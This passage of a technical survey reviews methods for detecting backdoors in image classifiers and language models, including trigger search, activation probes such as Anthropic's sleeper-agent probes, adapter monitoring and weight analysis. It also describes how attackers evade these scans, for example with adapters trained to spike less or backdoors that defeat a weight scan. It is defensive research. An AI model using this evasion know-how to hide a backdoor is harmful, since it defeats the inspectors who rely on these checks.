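The attack success rate, the obvious measure of a candidate trigger, gives a search little guidance. On 32 images it can take only 33 values, and most small improvements don't change any predicted label. Suppose a candidate gives the target label a probability of 0.30 on some image, while the most likely other label has 0.60. If a small change to the trigger moves these to 0.40 and 0.50, the trigger is much closer to working, but the image still counts as a failure.

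DeBackdoor replaces the plain success rate with a smoothed one. For each image, it subtracts the highest probability of any other label from that of the target label to get a difference δ. It then averages

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−λδ))

over the images. The constant λ controls the smoothing, and as it grows, the score approaches the plain success rate. In the example, δ rises from −0.3 to −0.1. With λ = 10, the image's score rises from 0.05 to 0.27, so the search can tell that the change helped.

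Popovic and colleagues report the best results with λ = 0.6, but this value doesn't fit the published formula. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the score cannot exceed about 0.65, yet DeBackdoor flags a model when the score exceeds 0.95. The experiments may have used the model's raw outputs before their conversion to probabilities, since these can differ by much more than 1. An inspector who has only the probabilities can recover these differences by subtracting the probabilities' logarithms.

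#### The search procedure

DeBackdoor searches with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate so that it doesn't get stuck. For each possible target label, it proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a random trigger from the template.
2. Change one detail, such as a pixel's value or the patch's location.
3. Compute the smoothed score of the new trigger on 32 clean images.
4. Keep the new trigger if it scores higher. If it scores lower, keep it with a probability that depends on a number called the temperature.
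5. Lower the temperature and return to step 2, for up to 10,000 rounds.

At step k out of s, the temperature is ε × (1/(k + ε) − 1/(s + ε)), where ε controls how fast the temperature falls. With s = 10,000 and ε = 100, it is 0.98 at the first step, 0.49 at step 100, 0.08 at step 1,000 and 0 at the end. The search therefore explores widely at first and later accepts almost only improvements. In theory, simulated annealing reaches the best possible trigger if it runs for long enough, but this guarantee doesn't cover a search that stops after 10,000 steps.

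A full search takes 32 × 10,000 = 320,000 queries per label if the inspector stores the current trigger's score instead of recomputing it. That makes 3.2 million queries for ten labels and about 13.8 million for 43 traffic-sign labels. On an ordinary data-centre graphics card, patch searches took 16 to 66 seconds per label, depending on the model. For warping and faint noise, 1,000 steps were enough.

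As with Neural Cleanse, finding a source-specific trigger takes a separate search for each source class. Such searches also work if the attacker gave each class a different target.

#### Results and limits

On the Trojan Detection Challenge models, DeBackdoor had a ROC-AUC of 1.0 for all blended triggers and for patches on three of the four datasets. For patches on the fourth, handwritten digits, it was 0.9. Some of these patches covered 10×10 pixels of a 28×28 image, which is enough to redraw the digit, so the search could find a successful "trigger" in a clean model too. Every wrong target label DeBackdoor gave for these models was 8, probably because other digits are easy to turn into an 8.

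DeBackdoor also had a ROC-AUC of 1.0 in every test on two attacks whose triggers differ from image to image, one based on warping and the other on faint noise. AEVA did little better than guessing on the warping attack, and B3D beat guessing only on digits. For the noise attack, DeBackdoor searched for a single fixed pattern, which worked because the attack had also made the models sensitive to patterns that work on any image.

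Backdoored models can score below the standard 95% threshold even when the ROC-AUC is perfect. With traffic signs and a noise attack that gives each class its own target, the average score was 59.3% for backdoored models and 10.2% for clean ones, so many of the backdoored models must have fallen below the threshold. Popovic and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold when the template only approximates the attack, but an inspector with one model and no reference models has little basis for choosing a new value.

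In a wider comparison on four datasets, DeBackdoor detected between 74% and 100% of backdoored models, with at most 4% false alarms. FreeEagle, a white-box method that looks for abnormal activations, detected between 70% and 100%, with at most 5% false alarms. FreeEagle did better than DeBackdoor in three of the 24 settings, all on traffic signs. Popovic and colleagues took most of the figures for other methods from an earlier paper, so the comparison is not strictly on the same models.

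DeBackdoor's main limit is its templates, because it may miss a trigger that none of them can approximate. However, templates can sometimes help detect unexpected triggers. In one attack, a photograph of a ram set off the backdoor only if the ram stood in a green meadow. DeBackdoor detected all of the models with this backdoor, FreeEagle detected 62%, and Neural Cleanse detected none.

### Checking a model without looking for a trigger

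An inspector with many reference models may not need to search for a trigger. One alternative is MNTD, a classifier that Xu and colleagues train on such models' outputs. In what they call jumbo learning, they give each backdoored reference model a different, randomly chosen backdoor, so that the inspector doesn't need to know the attacker's method. The inspector has the reference models' weights and can use their gradients to choose the most informative inputs for the ten queries to the suspect model.

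MNTD shifts nearly all the work from querying the suspect model to training reference models, and its result depends on how closely they resemble the suspect model. MNTD did worse than DeBackdoor on the Trojan Detection Challenge models, which Popovic and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between those models and MNTD's reference models. The competition's backdoored models were also unusually hard to recognise because their makers had fine-tuned them from clean models and trained them to look statistically similar to clean ones.

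*Prompting the Unseen* (2024) uses visual prompting, which applies a trained classifier to a new task without changing its weights. The inspector adds the same border of pixels to every image in the new task and adjusts the border until the classifier's labels correspond to the new task's labels. For example, a traffic-sign classifier could be used to sort photographs of animals, with "stop" standing for "cat". A backdoor distorts how the model separates its classes, so a backdoored model should adapt less well, and low accuracy on the new task is a warning sign. The inspector needs labelled images for the new task and enough queries to adjust the border. Known clean models would also help as a comparison, because some pairs of tasks match poorly even without a backdoor.

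*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) presents DistScan, which scans an object detector by examining the candidate boxes it produces before it filters out duplicates. DistScan therefore can't be used if the supplier's service returns only the final boxes. On attacks that affect a whole scene, DistScan averaged 96.3% accuracy in two main test settings, while ODSCAN, which looks for a small patch, scored 50% throughout.

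### Queries, outputs and accuracy compared

The accuracy figures in this table come from different sets of models, so they don't rank the methods:

| Method | Output needed | Queries | Needed besides the model | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3D | Probabilities | 100 per image per step | Clean or synthetic images | 97.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| AEVA | Labels | 200 per image per step | 40 clean images per class | 93.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
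| Trigger approximation | Predictions | 2,500 for the filter stage in the example above | Clean images, a list of filters | ROC-AUC 0.93 on TrojAI models |
| DeepInspect | Gradients, as described | Not a query-only search | No clean images | All models correct on five benchmarks |
| DeBackdoor | Probabilities | 320,000 per label | 32 clean images, trigger templates | ROC-AUC 0.9 to 1.0 on competition models |
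| MNTD | Probabilities | 10 | Clean data, many reference models | Average ROC-AUC 0.97 |

Two of the papers also ran white-box detectors on the same models, which gives a fairer idea of what the missing access costs. Dong and colleagues compared B3D with Neural Cleanse and TABOR, a refinement of it. Guo, Li and Liu compared AEVA with Neural Cleanse and DL-TND, the detector by Wang, Zhang and colleagues that needs one clean image per class. The AEVA rows show averages over four types of attack:

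| Models | Neural Cleanse | Second white-box method | Black-box method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | TABOR, 95.5% | B3D, 97.5% |
| German traffic signs | 100% | TABOR, 100% | B3D, 100% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 96.0% | TABOR, 95.0% | B3D, 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | DL-TND, 99.2% | AEVA, 93.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.4% | DL-TND, 99.6% | AEVA, 97.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | 94.8% | DL-TND, 99.3% | AEVA, 98.0% |

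The black-box methods roughly match Neural Cleanse, but AEVA trails DL-TND by 1 to 5.5 percentage points, so the size of the gap depends on which white-box method they are compared with. Guo, Li and Liu count a backdoored model as detected only if AEVA flags the right label and no others, while Dong and colleagues allow extra labels. Most of the triggers in both papers were small, and both teams were testing their own methods.

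These comparisons also leave out the time that queries take on a paid service. At ten queries per second, DeBackdoor's 3.2 million queries for a ten-label model would take about 89 hours. AEVA would need 20 hours for a single round of gradient estimates across ten labels. MNTD would finish in one second, once the inspector had trained the reference models.

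## Reading activations and weights

A backdoor has to leave some trace inside the network, so an inspector who can look inside may not need to search through possible triggers. The trace can appear in the activations, which change with every input, or in the weights, which stay the same. Some methods can find a backdoor before anyone uses it, but others detect it only when an input triggers it.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

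In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) borrow an idea from neuroscience, where researchers apply a current to part of a brain and observe the response. They change the activation of one artificial neuron, hold the rest of its layer fixed, and record how the output for each label changes. In their illustration, a neuron has an activation of 20 when the network is given an ordinary picture of an aeroplane, and the output for "car" is 0.1. When they raise the neuron's activation to 70, the output for "car" rises to 1.2 and the network's answer changes to "car".

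If the neuron belongs to a backdoor, the same jump should occur with a picture from any other class, because the trigger has to work on all of them. The scanner, called ABS, therefore needs only one clean image per label. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean images and record the activations.
2. For each neuron, try a range of activation values and note how far each label's output rises above its normal level.
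3. For each label, keep the smallest rise found on any image from another class.
4. Subtract the second-highest label's rise from the highest, and select the ten neurons with the largest differences.
5. For each of these neurons, use gradients to build a small input pattern that excites it and changes the other neurons in the layer as little as possible.
6. Paste the pattern onto clean images and count how many receive the suspected label.

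The subtraction in step 4 removes neurons that represent ordinary features. Suppose one neuron raises "car" by 5 and "truck" by 4.5. It scores only 0.5 and probably responds to something that cars and trucks share, such as wheels. A neuron that raises "car" by 4 and every other label by 0.3 or less scores at least 3.7, so it is the better candidate even though it raises "car" by less.

Step 5 removes more false candidates. In an ordinary network, many neurons respond to the same parts of an image, so an input that strongly excites one usually excites others, and these may cancel its effect. A backdoor neuron is more independent, so a small pattern can excite it more easily.

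ABS samples each neuron's effect instead of computing it exactly. In a network with the common ReLU activation function, a graph of the output against a single neuron's activation is a chain of straight-line segments. The number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and the exact calculation took hours on a complex network. ABS measures the output at a few points and adds more wherever the line bends.

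Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. The reconstructed triggers worked on 77% to 100% of images in the backdoored models. These included models with colour filters as triggers, which ABS can reconstruct by searching for a transformation that combines each pixel with the maximum, minimum and average of its neighbours. Neural Cleanse needs far more data than ABS. When triggers covered 6% of a CIFAR-10 image, it detected about 67% of backdoored models using all 50,000 training images, but only 20% using one image per class.

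Some patterns also worked well on clean models, with success rates of up to 80%. Two of them made the models classify other images as "deer" and resembled antlers, which most deer in CIFAR-10 have. These are natural triggers, and an inspector who looked only at the success rate could mistake them for an attack. ABS therefore compares each candidate's success rate with those of 100 randomly chosen neurons in the same model, and raises an alarm only for an outlier. With one image per class, a CIFAR-10 success rate is measured on at most ten images, so a single image can change it by ten percentage points.

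ABS assumes that exciting a single neuron is enough to produce the target. This held in the tests, where models had between two and eight such neurons on average and any one of them led to a working trigger. A backdoor that needed several neurons at once could escape detection. Searching for groups quickly becomes impractical because a layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. ABS also assumes that the trigger works on inputs from every class, so it isn't designed for source-specific triggers.

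### Measuring which activations win

Other detectors use the activations of a whole layer. Triggered inputs often produce different activations from clean inputs, which researchers call latent separability. Early detectors clustered the activations or measured the distances between them. An attacker can defeat both approaches by training the model to produce more similar activations for triggered and clean inputs.

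Zhang, Bai and colleagues, in *BARBIE*, a paper from a 2025 security conference, measure something that an attacker can't remove so easily. Triggered activations have to control the output, or the backdoor would not work. To measure this control, the researchers mix the activations from an input of class b with those from an input of class k, and find the point at which the answer changes to k:

score(b→k) = the smallest β for which g((1 − β)·v_b + β·v_k) = k

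Here v_b and v_k are the two sets of activations, and g is the part of the network after them. Suppose an inspector mixes the activations from an image of a ship with those from an image of a frog. If the answer changes to "frog" when the frog's share reaches 0.45, the score is 0.45. If it changes only at 0.65, the ship's activations have an unusually strong influence on the output.

In preliminary tests on CIFAR-10, two average scores from a clean model were 0.44 and 0.52. When a patch trigger worked on every class, the target label averaged 0.65. With a source-specific trigger, the source class's average fell to 0.32. With a trigger that differed from image to image, the target label's average fell to 0.17. A detector therefore has to look for both unusually low and unusually high scores.

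These tests used triggered images, which an inspector doesn't have. BARBIE instead constructs activations from the model itself. For each label, it searches an inner layer for two sets of activations that lead to that label, one that resembles normal activations and one that exaggerates anything abnormal. It computes scores from both sets and flags the model if they fall outside the range for clean models. FeatureRE also searches among activations, but it looks for an input change that produces them. BARBIE searches only the inner layer, so it needs no images, but it doesn't give the inspector a trigger to show the supplier.

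Zhang and colleagues tested BARBIE on more than 10,000 image classifiers with 14 types of attack. Compared with seven other detectors, it raised the average true positive rate by 17.05% for triggers that work on every class, 27.72% for source-specific triggers and 43.17% for triggers that differ between images. It also produced fewer false alarms. Against attacks designed to hide differences between activations, it detected 99.98% of backdoored models on average. The method compares fixed labels, so it would need substantial changes to work on a chatbot.

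### Watching an adapter for spikes

For a language model with an adapter, an inspector can look for unusual activations inside the adapter. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, consider someone who downloads a LoRA adapter from a stranger and uses it with a trusted base model. The adapter adds a term to some of the base model's calculations:

y = W·h + (α/r)·B·A·h

W is a fixed weight matrix of the base model and h is its input. The adapter's matrix A compresses h into a small number, r, of values, and its matrix B expands them again. The constant α sets the adapter's strength. A model can have hundreds of places, or sites, where an adapter adds such a term.

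LoRAScan reads the compressed numbers, A·h, because everything the adapter does at a site has to pass through them. A trigger tends to cause a large activation at a few tokens and leave the rest of the prompt unaffected. For each site, LoRAScan measures this with

s = M·log(1 + M/a)

where M is the largest activation at any token in the prompt and a is the average over all tokens. With natural logarithms, a site with a maximum of 8 and an average of 1 scores 8·ln 9, or about 17.6. If the average is 4, the same maximum scores only 8·ln 3, or about 8.8, because the high activation is spread over more of the prompt.

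Before deployment, the defender runs 40 clean prompts and keeps the 5% of sites whose scores vary least. At these sites, even a moderate spike stands out. For each new prompt, LoRAScan standardises the scores at the selected sites, averages them, and rejects the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the median for the clean prompts plus 4.45 times their median absolute deviation.

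Obidov and colleagues tested 75 backdoored adapters on five language models. LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered prompts, and ONION, which looks for words that don't fit the text, rejected 72.10%. The choice of sites made a large difference:

| Sites monitored | Triggered prompts rejected | Clean prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The 5% that vary least | 98.49% | 96.59% |
| A random 5% | 54.94% | 98.46% |
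| First layer with an adapter | 48.22% | 98.86% |
| Last layer with an adapter | 12.36% | 98.28% |
| All sites | 81.24% | 97.73% |

LoRAScan wrongly rejected 3.41% of clean prompts, far more than the roughly 0.1% expected at its threshold if the scores followed a normal distribution. At that rate, a service that handles 100,000 clean prompts a day would wrongly reject about 3,400 of them. The 40 calibration prompts came from a general collection of instructions, so an operator might reject fewer clean prompts by calibrating on a larger sample of its own users' prompts.

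The check takes about 30 milliseconds per prompt and needs no gradients. The company that hosts an adapted model can run the check, but a customer who sees only the generated text can't. Obidov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method could train an adapter to produce weaker spikes.

### Training a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. To train one for a known backdoor, the inspector runs the model on inputs that set it off and on inputs that don't, and records the activations at the last token. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

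w = average with the backdoor active − average with it inactive

The probe scores any new input by multiplying its activations by w, entry by entry, and adding up the results. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with averages of (3, 1) when the backdoor is active and (1, 1) when it isn't. The direction w is (2, 0). An input with activations of (2.8, 4) scores 5.6 and one with (1.2, 4) scores 2.4, so a threshold of 4, halfway between the scores of the two averages, separates them. The second neuron doesn't affect the score because its average is the same in both groups.

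Reese and colleagues tested such probes on 40 of the language models trained for a TrojAI round. Each backdoor had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response. They inserted the trigger at a random point in a text and removed everything after it. They counted the backdoor as active only if the model produced the attacker's response within the next 50 tokens. They then trained one probe on the input embeddings and one on the output of each layer.

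A probe could do well on this task just by recognising the trigger's last word. To prevent this, the researchers repeated the experiment with clean texts that ended in the same word. Probes on the input embeddings then did no better than guessing, but probes on later layers still worked. For most backdoors, performance levelled off after about the fourth layer.

The best probe for each backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935, with or without the misleading last word. The result depended mainly on how the attacker had built the training examples:

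| Position of the attacker's response in training | Average ROC-AUC of the best probe |
|---|---|
| Directly after the trigger | 0.998 |
| At a random point after the trigger | 0.865 |
| All backdoors | 0.935 |

A likely explanation is that the probe reads the activations just after the trigger. If the response always comes next, the model has to prepare it at that point, but if the response can come later, the activations may not show a clear sign of it yet. An inspector doesn't know which kind of training the attacker used, so 0.865 is the safer figure to plan with. Even this may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers picked the best layer using the same test data they used to measure its performance.

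These probes also need examples of the trigger, which an inspector usually lacks. In 2024, Anthropic showed that a probe can sometimes work without them. Its researchers used backdoored models called "sleeper agents", whose triggers make them write vulnerable code or insult the user. They trained the probes on generic pairs of exchanges. In one pair, for example, a user asks whether the model is doing something dangerous, and the model answers "yes" in one exchange and "no" in the other. The difference between the activations for the two exchanges gave a direction that separated prompts that set off the backdoor from other prompts, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99.

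The same generic pairs worked across several base models, triggers, training methods and harmful behaviours. Anthropic's explanation is that these models represent very prominently whether a prompt will set off the backdoor, so almost any related question yields the right direction. But the researchers planted all of these backdoors themselves. A backdoor whose behaviour is unrelated to danger, such as recommending a particular product, might not be visible along the same direction.

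### Noticing a backdoor and finding one in advance

Even a probe with a perfect ROC-AUC can't find a backdoor in advance, because its scores look normal until a prompt contains the trigger. LoRAScan and the substitution tests have the same limitation.

Qin, Hua and colleagues have tried to bridge this gap in language models by working backwards from the harmful behaviour. They assume the inspector knows what the backdoor does but not what triggers it. They consider triggers that depend on meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than on a particular string of characters. They search for a vector that produces the harmful behaviour when added to the model's activations, then interpret it by comparing it with the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. This recovered the triggers in simple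 test models but failed in more realistic ones.

Sparse autoencoders had also given disappointing results in TrojAI. Reese and colleagues describe a test on a clean question-answering model and a backdoored one whose trigger was the word "playfully". The researchers expected the trigger to change which features were active in the backdoored model but not in the clean one. In several layers, the changes were larger in the backdoored model, but this also happened on harmless inputs, so the researchers couldn't attribute the changes to the trigger.

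*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark, compares detection methods on several kinds of attack, including one designed to evade detection. Some methods could detect that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. An inspector may therefore have good reason to reject a language model without being able to identify the backdoor.

### Classifying models by their weights

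Weight analysis doesn't require any inputs, so it can be done without the trigger. The usual approach is to train a classifier on the weights of models known to be clean or backdoored. The classifier doesn't need information about what the models do, so the same basic method can work on models for images, text or malware detection.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that in one TrojAI round, the average size of a model's weights was useless for telling backdoored models from clean ones. This was contrary to the expectation that a backdoored model would have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier that looked at the size of each layer's weights separately reached an accuracy of 64%, so the weights did contain some evidence of backdoors.

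Their own detector uses the individual weights. It goes through these steps:

1. Collect clean and backdoored models with the same architecture as the suspect.
2. If all the models started from the same pre-trained model, subtract that model's weights, which leaves only what training changed.
3. Rescale each block of weights so that differences in overall size don't dominate.
4. Find the 25 blocks that best separate the clean models from the backdoored ones, then the 1,000 most informative weights within them.
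5. Train a linear classifier, which gives each of these weights a coefficient and adds up the results.

The selection in step 4 is necessary because a model may have many millions of weights, while the inspector may have only a few dozen reference models. With so many weights, some would separate the reference models by chance, and the classifier could overfit.

Models trained from scratch are also hard to compare weight by weight, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Two networks can compute the same thing with their neurons in different positions, so the hundredth weight in one may correspond to the seven-hundredth in the other. Huster and colleagues therefore sort the weights in each block from smallest to largest, which discards their positions but keeps all their values. For example, the lists (0.3, −0.1, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.3, 0.8).

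Reese and colleagues give the ROC-AUC of this detector with and without sorting:

| Models | Starting point | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random weights | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random weights | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| German traffic signs | Random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Street scenes, MobileNet | Pre-trained model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
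| Street scenes, ResNet | Pre-trained model | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Street scenes, vision transformer | Pre-trained model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting improved detection for most models trained from scratch but worsened it for models fine-tuned from a pre-trained one. Fine-tuning probably leaves most neurons in their original roles, so their positions still carry information. An inspector should therefore find out how the supplier trained the model before choosing a version of the detector.

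The detector did very well in some TrojAI rounds and failed in others. The unsorted version had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in a round on image classifiers and 0.97 in one on question answering. In the thirteenth round, on object detectors, it scored 0.52, while ODSCAN's trigger search reached 0.926. A simpler classifier that used summary statistics of the weights, such as their averages and extremes, scored 0.75 in the same round.

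### Why larger models are harder

Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis performs worse on larger models, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. A small network that uses most of its capacity for its main task has little room for a backdoor, so the attacker has to make changes that stand out. In a large network, the attacker can spread many tiny changes over weights that the main task barely uses.

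Model size may not explain the whole decline. A larger model also gives the classifier more weights to examine, so the classifier needs more reference models to avoid overfitting. Architectures are also hard to compare, because a backdoor may be easier to see in one than in another.

Language models show a similar decline. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites work on detecting backdoored adapters from their weights, in which the ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion, and thresholds that worked for one size didn't work for the other. One of the adapter detectors Khilar describes needed 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each base model, which few inspectors could collect.

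### Reading the trigger from fine-tuned weights

Khilar's own method needs no backdoored examples, and it looks for the trigger, not just whether the model has a backdoor. The inspector needs the suspect model's weights, the base model that the supplier fine-tuned, and about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model. The clean versions can perform different tasks from the suspect.

The method assumes that training a model to detect a particular token must change the weights that process that token. For each token in the vocabulary, it multiplies the token's usual representation in the base model by the change in the weights. A large result means that fine-tuning has strongly altered how the model handles that token.

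These raw results are nearly useless on their own, because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the task. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's result with its normal range in the clean models:

z = (result for the suspect − average for clean models) ÷ standard deviation for clean models

Suppose the token "city" has a result of 9.0 in the suspect model, and the clean models average 8.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z is 1. If "ledger" has a result of only 3.0, but the clean models average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10, so "ledger" is the more suspicious token even though its raw result is smaller.

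The method repeats this calculation in several early layers and takes each token's highest z. It then returns the top token made up of three or more letters. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The inspector can then try phrases containing that word.

Khilar fixed the procedure before creating the final test triggers. In ordinary backdoored models, the top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 cases, across two small language models with different architectures. To pass, the method also had to avoid decoys, harmless phrases in the same training data that shared some of the trigger's wording.

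The method recovered the trigger in 0 of 16 models when the attacker knew about it. Evading the method doesn't necessarily make the backdoor any less effective. Khilar explains why the method fails in these cases but does not offer a fix. A token that sets off bad behaviour when the inspector tries it is strong evidence of a backdoor, but failing to find such a token is weak evidence that a model is clean if its supplier might have prepared for the scan.

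When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The method therefore detects traces of the backdoor rather than the backdoor itself, and an inspector can't remove the backdoor by resetting the suspicious weights. The test models had well under a billion parameters and learned a simple task about capital cities, so the result may not carry over to commercial language models.

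*Watch the Weights* (2025) combines weights with activations. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights and uses them to monitor prompts. It argues that methods based on activations alone struggle with new threats because they need examples of abnormal inputs, and no collection of examples can cover every backdoor. According to Khilar, the method flagged between 56% and 100% of prompts that set off a backdoor, with false alarms on at most 1% of clean prompts. Choosing the directions doesn't require knowing the trigger, but the method detects a backdoor only when a prompt triggers it.

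### What works with activations alone

A supplier who wants to keep the weights private may offer an interface that returns activations. This rules out most of the methods that can check a model before deployment:

| Method | What it checks | What it needs from the model | Works with activations alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron stimulation, Liu and colleagues | Model | Control of single neurons, and gradients | No |
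| Competing activations, Zhang and colleagues | Model | The ability to run later layers on constructed activations | No |
| Adapter spikes, Obidov and colleagues | Each prompt | Activations inside the adapter | Yes |
| Linear probe, Anthropic | Each prompt | Activations from one layer | Yes |
| Linear weight classifier, Huster and colleagues | Model | Weights | No |
| Trigger tokens from weights, Khilar | Model | Weights, and those of the base model | No |

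LoRAScan needs the compressed numbers from inside the adapter, and a supplier who has merged the adapter into the base model may not be able to provide them without changing the software. A probe needs activations from only one layer, but the inspector has to find out which layer works best, so the supplier should at first provide activations from every layer. The inspector should choose the prompts independently of the supplier, as with clean samples.

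If the interface also lets the inspector overwrite activations, the inspector could carry out the first four steps of ABS and find neurons that push every input towards one label. Without gradients, however, the inspector could not easily build a trigger to confirm a suspected backdoor. The inspector could also compute the scores in BARBIE, although constructing the activations without gradients could take a great many queries.

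A supplier might agree to release a small part of the model for weight analysis. The unsorted version of the linear classifier uses only 1,000 weights and the scale of the blocks they come from. These would reveal very little about a model with millions of parameters. The inspector would still need reference models with the same architecture and some assurance that the numbers came from the model in use. Nobody has reported trying this.

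## Finding triggers in language models

Trigger inversion improves a candidate trigger in small steps, which is difficult with text. Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, but describe large language models as an unsolved security challenge. Several recent scanners for these models therefore first look for something other than the trigger, such as the attacker's target or leftover training data.

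### Why image methods do not carry over

Searching for triggers with gradients is harder in text than in images, because there are no intermediate values between two tokens and swapping one for the other can change the output abruptly. In an image, a pixel's brightness can rise from 10 to 10.5, and a gradient shows whether that makes a candidate trigger work better. Trying every phrase is also impractical, since testing all 2.7×10¹³ three-token phrases from a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens on a single prompt would take about 860 years at 1,000 model runs per second. Google's Gemma models have 256,000 tokens, which gives about 600 times as many phrases.

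The output is an even bigger obstacle. Neural Cleanse can try each label in turn, but a backdoored language model's target can be any text. Shen, Cheng and colleagues calculate in *BAIT* that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a seven-token target is one of 32,000⁷ possible sequences, or about 3.4×10³¹.

They also point out that a trigger has to work on many prompts, while a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, often has to work on only one. Each token in the target response also adds a goal to the search, because one wrong token early on can change everything after it.

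Shen and colleagues nevertheless tried to search for the trigger and the target together. They adjusted a candidate trigger until different prompts led to the same next token, took that token as the first word of the target, and repeated the process for the second word. On a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky", four search methods each ended with a loss of around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target. Across 122 models, five methods adapted in this way had an average ROC-AUC of only 0.61.

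### Making the choice of token differentiable

A text classifier has a short list of possible targets, so the inspector's only difficulty is that the input consists of discrete tokens. Two scanners from 2022, PICCOLO and DBS, handle this by replacing the choice of a token with numbers they can adjust using gradients.

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. Picking a token is equivalent to multiplying this table by a vector that has a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other. DBS lets the entries be fractions instead. If the vocabulary were just "film", "seriously" and "the", the fractions 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 would give the embedding

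0.2·e(film) + 0.7·e(seriously) + 0.1·e(the)

The gradient then shows which fractions to raise, much as it does for the fractional masks used on images.

No user can type a blend of three words, and a blend may work when none of the real tokens does. The search therefore has to push the fractions towards 0 and 1. A common method is to compute them from scores with a softmax function and gradually lower its temperature. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give fractions of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1, but 0.98, 0.02 and almost 0 at a temperature of 0.25. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, describe the DBS procedure as similar to annealing. They also note that PICCOLO's detector has a number of settings chosen by experiment. PICCOLO searches the space of embeddings.

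Both scanners need gradients, so neither can run through a commercial API. DBS also did poorly when Shen and colleagues adapted it to models that generate text. Its ROC-AUC was 0.64, which was still the highest of the five adapted methods.

### Building a trigger one token at a time

Li and colleagues avoid gradients by building the trigger greedily. Their method, BABI, is for language models used as classifiers, for example to label film reviews as positive or negative. For each possible target label, it goes through these steps:

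1. Exclude tokens that naturally suggest the target label.
2. Insert each remaining token into clean reviews, score it, and keep the best 20.
3. Combine each of the 20 with every other token, in both orders, and keep the best 20 pairs.
4. Extend the pairs to three tokens in the same way, trying every order.

With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the search scores about 4.8 million candidates (30,000 + 1.2 million + 3.6 million) instead of 2.7×10¹³. This shortcut depends on each part of the trigger having some effect on its own, because the search drops any token that doesn't rank among the best 20.

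The first step is necessary because a word such as "magnificent" pushes a review towards "positive" in any model. No list of such words is likely to be complete, so Li and colleagues add a penalty to the score:

L = M + λ·K

M is the average probability of the correct label minus that of the target label, so it is low when the candidate works. K measures how similar the model's activations for the candidate are to its activations for clean examples of the target label. Suppose λ is 40, the value used in the main experiments. If "magnificent" has an M of −0.9 and a K of 0.05, it scores 1.1. If "seriously" has an M of −0.8 and a K of 0.02, it scores 0. Lower scores are better, so "seriously" ranks first even though it is slightly less effective at changing the label.

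Li and colleagues tested BABI on five clean and five backdoored versions of FLAN-T5 small, with the trigger "Tell me seriously." The token "seriously" was among the top five single tokens for all five backdoored models. The search found the complete phrase in two of them, ranking it first in one and second in the other. Two detection measures, plotted together, separated the backdoored models' target label from all the other cases, but the test covered only ten small models and one trigger phrase. The researchers also used the original FLAN-T5 to exclude suggestive words, although they criticise other detectors for relying on clean models.

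BABI uses the probability of each label and the activations of one inner layer, so an ordinary API would not be enough. An inspector with only the probabilities could leave out the penalty, but would then depend on a good list of excluded words. With 50 clean reviews, scoring 4.8 million candidates would also take about 240 million queries for each label.

### Looking for the target first

BAIT, the scanner by Shen and colleagues, reconstructs the target instead of the trigger. It exploits the way language models learn to generate text, one token at a time. A model trained to answer a trigger with "Click this link for more information" learns that "Click" follows the trigger, but also that "this" follows "Click", and so on. An inspector who supplies the first word may therefore get the rest of the target without the trigger.

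Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. If the model has already produced the first t − 1 tokens of the target, the average probability that it continues with token t is at least about

ε·α^(2t/m) ÷ [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m)) ÷ (V − 1)]

Here ε is the share of poisoned training examples, m is the length of the target and V is the vocabulary size. α is the average probability that the model gives to the whole target when the trigger is present, and β is the same average for normal responses to clean prompts.

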